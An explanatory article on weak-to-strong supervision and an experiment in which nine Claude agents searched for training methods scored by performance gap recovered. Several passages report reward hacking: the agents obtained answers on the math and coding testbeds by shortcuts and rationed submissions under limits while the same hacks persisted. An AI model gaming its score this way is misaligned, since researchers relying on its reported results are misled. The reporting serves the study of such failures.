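# AI agents searching for better weak-to-strong supervision methods

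## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and what does performance gap recovered measure?

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a capable AI model using only labels from a less capable one. The smaller model, called the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. The larger model, called the strong student, then trains on those labels. Researchers usually measure the student's improvement over its teacher with a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, describes a team of AI agents that searched for better weak-to-strong training methods and reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where human researchers had reached 0.23.

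Such methods are meant to address a problem with how developers now train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers people prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future system writes a million lines of intricate code, its reviewers may be unable to tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run. One response, called scalable oversight, gives the human supervisor better tools, such as another model that criticises the first. Weak-to-strong research instead looks for training methods that get good behaviour out of the stronger model even though its supervisor remains weak.

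Nobody can run that experiment directly, because it calls for a system that outperforms the people who supervise it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a laboratory stand-in in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system. Each experiment needs three training runs:

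1. The researchers train the small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher, and they use it to label a fresh set of examples.
2. They train the large model on the teacher's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task under good supervision.

PGR combines the three accuracies, all measured on the same test examples:

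PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher accuracy)

In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A student at 64.6% has closed 4.6 of those points and scores 0.23, while a student at 79.4% has closed 19.4 and scores 0.97. With a different teacher and ceiling, the same scores could correspond to quite different accuracies.

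### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task. For the first, they turned 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into two-way classification questions. In the second, the model had to give the best first move in chess puzzles. In the third, reward modelling on OpenAI's ChatGPT data, it had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred.

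Students trained on their teachers' labels, with no further technique, beat those teachers in almost every combination of sizes. How much they gained depended heavily on the task. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could pass 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, which is discouraging because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align their models.

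The best-known improvement in the paper is an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label. The confidence loss adds a term that strengthens the student's own prediction, even when it contradicts the label, so that the student can depart from labels that are probably wrong. This raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or made results worse.

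For chess, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, but the same method gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training on ordinary text prediction, using the ChatGPT conversations without their human ratings, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. No technique worked on every task, and the paper presents them as proofs of concept, not methods ready for use.

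### Why a student can outperform its teacher

It is not obvious that this should work, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher exactly and score a PGR of 0.

Their explanation is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. A large model that can write complicated code presumably learned a good deal during pretraining about whether code does what someone asked for. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the model's many concepts is wanted, rather than teach the concept.

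A simplified case shows how a student can learn the right rule from bad labels. Suppose that a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right 60% of the time, with its errors scattered at random. The true rule agrees with 60% of the labels, while a rule that is right about only 90% of reviews agrees with 58% of them. The true rule therefore fits the faulty labels better than similar but less accurate rules do. A student that already has the concept of a positive review can learn the true rule quickly, whereas memorising the teacher's individual errors would take much more training. Real errors, however, cluster on particular kinds of example. If a teacher regularly prefers the longer of two answers, a student can learn that habit as easily as the intended rule.

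The 2023 experiments show both tendencies. Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, and when a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but a real weak supervisor would not have those labels. Yet larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

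Burns and colleagues also tested elicitation more directly by fitting a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, using correct labels. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% on a model first trained on weak labels. A model fully trained on correct labels reached 82%. Training on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations, as one would expect if the labels elicited knowledge the model already had.

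The language models may have seen these tasks, or similar ones, in their pretraining text, which would have left unusually little to elicit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports a test on images that avoids this problem. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were vision models that had learned from pictures without labels. The PGR was between about 40% and 60%. This is evidence that elicitation does not depend on the model having seen the answers before, although it comes from a different kind of network and task.

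Theorists have since tried to work out when the effect must occur. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, for regression problems and under certain assumptions, that the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Geometrically, if the truth lies among the functions the student can express and the teacher lies outside them, then moving from the teacher to the nearest of those functions also moves towards the truth. If the student cannot express the truth, disagreeing with the teacher does not show that it has improved. The paper also warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues saw.

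In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyze how training on weak labels elicits a feature in small two-layer networks. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a low-dimensional region of the input space without fixing its exact direction. They prove that weak labels are then enough to find the direction, and that the number of examples needed grows as roughly the 3/2 power of the region's dimension, rather than with the dimension of the whole input. Their guarantee holds only down to an error level that depends partly on the teacher's own errors, so it explains why eliciting a feature can take few examples better than it explains why a student should surpass its teacher.

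### How the ratio behaves

PGR divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling, so the same gain in accuracy raises it more when the gap is small. One point of accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR when the gap is 20 points and 0.20 when it is 5. PGR can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if the student does worse than its teacher and above 1 if the student passes the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling is only the result of one way of training the large model on a finite set of correct labels.

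A poorly trained ceiling model inflates PGR. If the teacher is at 60% and the student at 70%, a ceiling of 80% gives a PGR of 0.50. If the researchers train the ceiling model carelessly and it reaches only 75%, the same student's PGR is 0.67, even though the student has not improved. A related error is to give the student an extra training step that the ceiling model doesn't get. Burns and colleagues avoided this in their reward-modelling test by giving both models the same preliminary round of text prediction.

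Small gaps are common. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on public preference datasets, using two families of open models, Llama and Qwen. The students had 8 billion parameters and the teachers had between 1 and 2 billion. They compared plain training and the confidence loss with their own method, ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal activations drift too far from those of the original pretrained model. The table shows three of their settings, tested on data from the same source as the training data. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, and the last three columns are PGR.

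| Models and dataset | Teacher | Ceiling | Gap | Plain training | Confidence loss | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 79.34 | 5.31 | 0.32 | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 79.23 | 3.49 | −0.88 | −0.66 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.31 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 6.62 | 10.6 |

The PGR of 10.6 in the bottom row means little because the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is only about a quarter of a point. The student gained 2.75 points on its teacher, a real but ordinary improvement, and dividing by such a small gap made the PGR large. Across seeds, the teacher's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points and the ceiling's had one of 0.72, so another set of seeds could have made the gap several times larger or negative. Le and colleagues warn about this and report plain differences in accuracy beside the PGR. Even in the top row,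 where the gap is usable, the accuracy of the student from plain training varied by 0.72 points between seeds, or about 0.14 of PGR. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the teacher's accuracy, the ceiling and the spread across seeds.

### Human-designed methods and the case for automated search

The first two rows of the table also suggest how well human-designed methods work on preference data. The confidence loss, the most successful technique of 2023 on language tasks, left both students worse than their teachers. ANCHOR recovered two thirds of the gap with one model family but less than a tenth with the other on the same dataset. Wen and colleagues got similar results when they tuned earlier methods by hand for their own experiment, with most scoring about 0.2.

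Some researchers have changed what the weak model contributes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticize the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which then revised them. The larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These results can't be converted into a PGR because there is no ceiling to compare them with. Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model on such criticisms, keeping only those that had led to a correct revised answer, which requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

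Progress by hand has thus been uneven, and there are many possible methods to try. Researchers can filter the labels, reweight them, change the loss, combine several students or use the student's internal activations, and any of these may work on one dataset and fail on the next. Trying many methods is therefore useful, provided that each result is easy to judge. Once the teacher's score and the ceiling are known, computing PGR for a new method takes one set of predictions, a subtraction and a division, with no human rater. Wen and colleagues call such a task "outcome-gradable" and contrast it with most alignment research, where a person has to decide whether a result is any good. An AI agent that proposes a method, runs it and revises it can use PGR in place of that judgement at every step, and get each score within hours.

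Performance gap recovered is calculated using the correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Each time researchers use the score to choose between two variants, a little information from those labels enters the design. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had checked their methods against correct labels many times, and for that reason they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets during development. An automated search can check the score far more often than a human team would, so it has a greater need for held-out models and datasets.

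## How was the agents' search set up?

Wen and colleagues fixed the weak teacher, the strong student and the test questions, and let the agents vary the training method. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent a combined 800 hours over five days searching for the method with the highest PGR. Each copy worked as a research agent, a language model that proposes, codes, runs and revises experiments on its own. Anthropic calls its version an Automated Alignment Researcher.

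A method could draw on the teacher's labels, on knowledge the student already had, or on both. Getting the answers any other way did not count as a solution. This task is broader than the one set by Burns and colleagues, who wanted to see how far a student generalizes beyond its teacher's labels.

### The two models

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion. Both are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Base" means the student had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, so it could have learned much that its answers did not readily show.

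Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives three reasons for choosing this pair. First, the performance gap between the two models is large, and PGR is hard to interpret when the gap is small. Second, the teacher does better than chance on all the tasks. If it were at chance on a two-way question, its labels would agree with the true rule no more often than with the opposite rule, and the student could not tell which to learn. Third, both models are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours, so an agent can try many ideas.

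The student is eight times larger than the teacher and comes from a later generation of Qwen models, so some of the gap probably comes from better training rather than size. All nine agents worked with this one model pair, so the search could favour methods that happen to suit it.

### The three testbeds

Wen and colleagues built three testbeds, each a classification task with two possible answers. In chat preference, the model picks the better of two responses to a user's request. In math verification, it judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. In coding verification, it judges whether a program correctly solves a programming problem.

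| Testbed | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are collections of human judgements about chat responses, while RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are benchmarks for reward models. DAPO-Math-17K is a large set of competition-style problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. TACO is a collection of programming problems sorted by difficulty. In-distribution tests use new examples from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution tests use a different source or, for coding, harder problems.

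Each testbed has two training sets besides its two test sets. The teacher learns from the first training set, which has correct labels, and then labels the second for the student. If the teacher labelled the same examples it learned from, it could repeat memorized answers, and its labels would be unrealistically good.

The researchers also tried to remove patterns that would let a model guess the label without judging the item. For example, if 80% of the programs written for very hard problems failed, a model could be right 80% of the time on those problems by answering "incorrect" whenever a problem looked very hard, without reading any code. Wen and colleagues therefore balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, which reduces that strategy's accuracy to 50%. They collected the programs from a variety of language models, so that a model could not infer the label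 from the writing style of a single one. They also made sure that a model could not solve the tasks by remembering its pretraining data.

### The methods the agents had to beat

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The simplest was to train the student on all of the teacher's labels, as Burns and colleagues had done.

The second method trained the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. A classifier attaches a probability to each answer, and if the teacher is right more often when it gives 95% than when it gives 55%, dropping the uncertain examples leaves a more accurate set of labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) is also motivated by the concern that some weak labels harm the student. However, filtering leaves the student with fewer examples, and mostly those that are easy for the teacher.

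Unsupervised elicitation doesn't use the teacher's labels. The student answers the questions from a prompt with no worked examples (a zero-shot prompt), and its own answers serve as the training signal. The researchers also wrote a version with a few worked examples in the prompt. They left it out of the main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base is poor at learning from such examples, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the released code.

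For critic training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the student, which is the stronger model, to write critiques that help the weaker teacher judge an item. Jin and colleagues instead had a small model criticize a larger one.

The researchers added a fifth baseline that involves no training. They gave the student each question with a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimized for its own pretrained models. This is a useful check on the other four baselines because a training method is not worth using if it scores no higher than a good prompt.

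### What each agent had to work with

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contained the teacher's predictions and the training and test questions without their correct labels. The researchers supplied code for training and running models, along with their own implementations of the baselines.

Three tools connected each agent's sandbox to the outside. The first sent the agent's predictions to the scoring server, a remote service that holds the correct labels, and returned a PGR. The second let the agent read and post findings on a forum shared by all nine agents, and the third let it upload its code and download other agents' code. The researchers kept these records outside the sandboxes to prevent agents from accidentally deleting them.

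The researchers also gave the agents different, deliberately vague starting directions. They suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations, and that another think about reweighting the training data. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, a machine-written summary of the experiment, gives the further example of combining weak-to-strong training with unsupervised elicitation. For comparison, the researchers ran a second team of nine agents without separate directions.

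Beyond this, Wen and colleagues let each agent choose when to analyse data, test a hypothesis or train a model, because fixed workflows had given worse results in preliminary runs.

### One research cycle

The following cycle is invented, but it uses only tools and habits that Wen and colleagues describe. The agent that began with the suggestion to reweight the data searches the forum posts and finds that another agent made a small gain by dropping examples whose labels the teacher was unsure about. It proposes keeping those examples but giving them less weight, so that the student still learns something from the hard cases.

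Before a full run, the agent tests the idea by training the student for a few minutes on a small part of the data and reading the training log. If the log shows that training has become unstable, the agent can correct the settings and try again. A search guided only by final scores might drop the idea instead.

It then trains the student on the full dataset, which takes up to two hours. *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, a machine-written summary of the code's documentation, describes the training technique as LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. This needs much less memory than training every weight.

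The trained student answers all the test questions, and the agent sends the answers to the scoring server. The server might return a PGR of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for the same method without the weights. Part of that difference may come from the random seed, so the agent repeats the run with other seeds. It also removes parts of the method one at a time to see which produced the gain. Finally, it posts the result to the forum, uploads its code and starts on a revision, and the other agents can build on what it found.

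If each training run took two hours, 800 hours would fit 400 consecutive runs. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the search, because the agents also spent time reading, coding and running smaller tests.

### What the scoring server measured

The scoring server received only a list of predictions, with no record of how the agent had produced them, so it scored a correct answer from a shortcut the same as one from a well-trained student. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment on other alignment problems that prevented some of these shortcuts by having agents submit a trained model and never showing them the test examples.

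Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this worsened reward hacking, which means raising the score without solving the intended problem. But they found that limiting submissions suppressed reward hacking only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

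The test data for chat preference included both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. The student did not train on the correct labels for these examples, but the agents used scores on them to decide which methods to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between versions of a method. The out-of-distribution examples therefore gave less protection than if the researchers had used them only once, at the end.

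*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses the term "overfitting tax" for what is lost by selecting with an imperfect score. Wen and colleagues kept some data out of the search. On math and coding, the agents found ways to get the answers without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge, so the researchers ran the search only on chat preference and kept the other two testbeds for checking whether the methods it found also worked elsewhere.

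### The released code

Wen and colleagues have published the datasets, the baselines and the agent under a licence that allows almost any use. Each testbed consists of a file of test questions, a file of labelled examples for training the teacher and a file of unlabelled examples for the student. To add a method, a researcher writes a program in a set format, which can use the teacher's stored predictions. A web dashboard starts the experiments, runs the scoring server and ranks the results.

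The agent can run in three ways, which do not protect the labels equally well. Running it as an ordinary process on the researcher's own computer is convenient for finding bugs, but the agent can then read the correct labels, so its scores mean little. A Docker container, which isolates a program from most of the computer it runs on, gives the agent access only to the files it is supposed to have. To run several agents in parallel, the code can rent graphics processors from RunPod, a cloud service. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to use the container or RunPod.

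### Earlier automated searches

Researchers have used language models to design training methods since at least 2024. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimize, for teaching a chat model human preferences. Their system trained a model with each function, scored it on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded by GPT-4, and gave GPT-4 the score before it proposed the next function. After about 100 functions, the best one scored 7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for DPO, a standard method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark not used in the search, the model trained with that function beat the model from before preference training in 72% of comparisons, compared with 79% for the model trained with DPO. Lu and colleagues instead put forward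 a function they named DiscoPOP, which had scored lower in the search but did consistently well on the held-out tests.

GPT-4 could change only the loss function in that experiment. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search over broader research ideas, which an automated system turned into code and ran. On one task, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best human expert's 68.8%. On another, training a small language model as quickly as possible, its best time was 19.7 minutes, compared with the human record of 2.1 minutes.

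Neither of these searches used PGR as its score. People had already used PGR to compare weak-to-strong methods by hand. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used it to compare several loss functions, data filters and probes. Akhbari compares ten automated research systems and lists PGR as the score for only one, Wen and colleagues' system. His selection is not exhaustive, so an earlier automated search scored by PGR may exist.

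## How large were the gains, and what did they depend on?

On chat preference, the agents raised the best PGR to 0.97, from the 0.23 that humans had reached by tuning existing methods. Anthropic estimates that the agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training and the text that Claude read and wrote.

Wen and colleagues report these results as PGR, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. It would be 7.4 percentage points if the gap between teacher and ceiling were 10 points, and 14.8 if the gap were 20. According to *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, the released code includes stored baseline results, which may let other researchers calculate the actual gain.

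Both figures are too large to be explained by luck in a single training run. Le and colleagues saw scores vary by about 0.7 points between seeds, which would change PGR by only 0.07 if the performance gap were 10 points. However, unlimited scoring on the same test set can inflate the final score by more than this variation.

### How strong were the baselines?

Most of the five baselines scored about 0.2. The best reached 0.23 on chat preference and probably about the same on coding, since Anthropic describes a later coding score of 0.47 as double the human baseline. Prompting had a weakness on coding because the student's predictions without training or worked examples were much weaker there than on math.

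The simplest of the five human baselines may have performed best on chat preference. Wen and colleagues caption the human result in one chart as their version of the 2023 weak-to-strong method, and in another as the strongest human baseline. If both captions refer to the same result, filtering the labels, training a critic and doing without the teacher all failed to beat plain training on the teacher's labels.

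These scores are ordinary by published standards, since Burns and colleagues almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap on reward modelling, their most similar task. The researchers also knew the methods well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had earlier introduced a way to train a pretrained model on labels it generates itself, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, and unsupervised elicitation is one of the four methods the researchers tuned.

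Even so, modest changes to these baselines seem to have raised scores a lot. The baseline that drops the teacher's uncertain labels scored no more than 0.23. One of the agents' methods starts similarly, training on the more confident half of the labels, but then continues on all the examples with smaller training steps, and it scored 0.68. Some of that difference may come from favourable seeds, but a researcher with a few more weeks to try variants might well have found the same method.

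An agent can make a large gain over an existing baseline without inventing much. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a test of research agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised a score for detecting volcanic cones on Mars from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing one standard object detector with another.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The agents and the human researchers had different jobs, though news coverage presented the result as a contest between them. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, for example, describes nine Claude instances beating a human team.

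| | Human tuning | Agents' search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Methods from earlier papers | The researchers' code for those methods |
| Task | Tune four existing methods | Find a better method of any kind |
| Working time | Two people for seven days | Nine agents for five days, about 800 agent-hours |
| Best PGR on chat preference | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The most important difference is that the two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to abandon them. If those methods can only reach about 0.2 with these models, more tuning would not have taken the researchers much further. The agents also benefited from the researchers' week of work, since they could read and reuse the code for every baseline.

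The agents also had far more working time. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for the seven days, they worked 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' total. Wen and colleagues don't report the computing budget or the number of scored runs behind the human result, so it is hard to say how many experiments each side ran.

The human and agent efforts may have cost similar amounts, although the agents worked about seven times as many hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on other alignment problems. At that rate, the humans' 112 hours would have cost $16,800 before computing, while the agents' 800 hours cost about $18,000 including computing. This comparison is rough, and the $18,000 excludes the researchers' work in building the testbeds, writing the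 baselines and improving the agents over many development runs.

The experiment therefore shows that a team of agents, with a good automatic score and plenty of attempts, can get much better results than people who know the field get from a week of tuning. It doesn't show that agents are better than people at inventing methods, because nobody asked the people to invent any. A closer test would give a human team the same starting code, computing budget and access to the scoring server, and let them try whatever they liked.

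Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose a method for reducing some alignment failure, such as deception. The agents' best methods scored higher than the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people proposed something. However, the agents could revise their methods many times after seeing the scores, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs at all. For that reason, Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. They also note that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores favours the agents. Neither experiment let people both invent methods and improve them.

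### The case for counting it as a win

Wen and colleagues say plainly that their agents outperform human researchers. They argue in part that the unequal hours are an advantage of using agents, because experienced researchers are scarce, while anyone with the money can start more agents. They suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours, which would free people to work on vaguer problems that need more judgement.

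Parallel agents can try many ideas at once, but they can't speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. A full training run in this experiment could take almost two hours, so a few hours would allow only two or three rounds of revision, however many agents took part.

Critics of automated research often say that current models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste is judged by results, trying a wide variety of ideas may work just as well. Their example is that estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct sounds elegant but may do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs.

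The best evidence that a large volume of attempts can replace judgement is that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. People who followed their own judgement would probably have tried those directions late or not at all. But replacing judgement with volume only works when failed attempts use few resources. That was true here, and Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. If each attempt took a month, choosing poor ideas would waste much more time.

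The researchers also say that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with them. If that remains true, people could supervise more research than they could do themselves. But this depends on the methods remaining understandable, and Wen and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce some that are hard to check.

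### Separate starting directions

The agents' score depended heavily on the starting directions the researchers gave them. In the team that reached 0.97, the agents had separate directions. *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, quotes the researchers describing these directions as "very ambiguous and short". PaperAgent's *How 9 Parallel Claude Agents Surpassed Human Researchers in Weak‑to‑Strong Supervision* reports that the nine agents in the other team all received the same prompt with no direction.

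The team with separate directions improved much faster and finished higher. The team without them still reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69, so more than half of the total improvement came without separate directions. The additional gain from separate directions is still large, given that the only extra human input was a short hint for each agent.

This comparison involves only two teams. Agents that read each other's findings can all copy a good idea that one of them finds early, so a team's nine agents are not independent trials, and a lucky start could affect the whole team's result. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an average relative improvement of 10.4% across the paper's 20 benchmarks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 9.6%, but long runs varied so much that the researchers declined to rank agents by these averages. Wen and colleagues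 found a much bigger difference between their two teams, so chance may not explain all of it, but only repeated runs with new teams would show how much of it came from the directions.

### Measuring the spread of ideas

Wen and colleagues think that the team without directions did worse because its agents converged on a few ideas, which they call entropy collapse. To measure this, they had Claude sort every idea that an agent proposed into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step of the search, they then calculated the Shannon entropy of the active agents' spread across the families:

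H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, and the sum runs over every family with at least one agent. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in the same family, and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if each works in a different one. If six agents work on self-training and the other three each work in a family of their own, the entropy is about 1.45 bits. If seven work on self-training and two on ensembles, it is about 0.76 bits.

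The agents stayed spread across more families of methods when they were given separate directions. Otherwise, they soon concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model's own predictions become its next training labels. Self-training is an obvious idea here because the student probably knows more than its teacher, and nine copies of the same model are likely to think of the same obvious ideas first.

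The measure has some weaknesses. As agents finish, the highest possible entropy falls, from 3.17 bits with nine agents to 2.32 with five, so part of any decline may reflect the smaller team. Wen and colleagues left out the final stage, when fewer than five agents remained, and marked on their chart how many agents and families were active. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling individual agents, which treats the agents as independent. The agents shared their findings, so this method probably understates how much two teams could differ by chance.

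The families are also broad. Two data-filtering methods may have little in common, and one method may combine filtering, confidence weighting and an ensemble. Low entropy means that the agents worked on the same general kind of method, but they may still have tried quite different things within it.

### Did diversity cause the higher score?

The two teams differed in more than diversity. People chose the directions, and some may have helped because they pointed to good ideas, regardless of what the other agents were doing. A third team whose nine agents all received the same promising direction would have helped separate the effect of diversity from the effect of good directions.

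Clark emphasizes that people supplied some of the diversity in research directions, and he is right that this experiment doesn't show agents finding a good range of directions without help. But he calls proposing directions the only meaningful human role in the work, which leaves out the people who built the testbeds, chose the score and caught the agents' shortcuts.

Evidence from other research agents is mixed on whether exploring more diverse ideas improves performance. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, compared several agent designs running on the same language model. Two of them, TheAIScientist and AIDE, explored a wider range of ideas than a third, Claude Code, and performed better overall. The designs also differ in other ways, which could account for some of the gap. When the design stayed the same and the language model changed, diversity was no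 longer decisive, because the models also differed in reasoning and coding ability.

Chen and colleagues used a similar entropy measure on ten alignment failures and found no correlation between diversity and performance. The diversity of ideas declined only slightly while scores kept rising. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. Convergence is evidently not a problem in itself, because agents can make steady progress by refining a family of methods that works. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the early favourite seems to have been a poorer choice.

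Human directions didn't help in the follow-up either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one researcher's written idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving each of the five agents in a team a separate human idea also made no difference. But these ideas were much more specific than the hints in the earlier experiment, and the agents had to implement them faithfully before trying anything else. The agents also used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and started with a shared survey of earlier research. Vague hints may therefore help where detailed proposals don't, or newer agents with a good survey may need less human direction of either kind.

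### Did the methods simply become more complicated?

A score can also rise because agents keep adding tricks to a method. A method with many parts is hard to reproduce, and some parts may help only on the data the agents searched on. Wen and colleagues tracked complexity by counting the lines in each method's code and in an outline of the method, and by having Claude rate the code.

All three measures of complexity rose with PGR early in the search. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity stayed almost level. The measures also count parts of a method that contribute nothing, but the agents usually found and removed such parts by testing the method without them.

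The later gains must have come mainly from changes that didn't make the methods longer, such as replacing a part with a better one or adjusting the settings. This gives only limited reassurance about overfitting, because an agent can fit a method to the test data without adding code, by changing a threshold or choosing a favourable seed.

The levelling off may also be specific to this experiment. In the follow-up, the agents' methods became more complex over time for all ten failures, according to ratings by Claude Sonnet 5. More complex methods tended to score higher, but Chen and colleagues attribute this mostly to timing, since later methods were both more complex and better. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

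### Lessons from development

Before the main experiment, Wen and colleagues tried several ways of organizing the agents. They saw consistent patterns over many development runs but did not validate them at full scale, so these results are more tentative than the comparison between the two teams.

One early version required the agents to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full and analyse the results, in that order. They did better without this fixed workflow. For example, a method might rely on the student's internal activations differing between good and bad answers. Under the workflow, an agent would plan and build the whole method before finding out whether the activations differ. Without it, agents tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment, and trained in full only if it held.

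Agents can still make progress with a fixed workflow, though. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent reads earlier results, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods, writes up its choice and waits for approval before training. These agents improved their scores on all ten failures, although they might have done better with more freedom. The effect of a fixed workflow may also depend on the model. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Opus stayed active throughout a 12-hour budget, while OpenAI's Codex started a long-running script early and then waited for it to finish.

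Wen and colleagues also had Claude write many specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, which gave much worse results than vague directions. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas also sounded convincing but failed in practice. An agent with a vague direction could change course after a bad early result, whereas one with a fixed idea kept using computing time on it.

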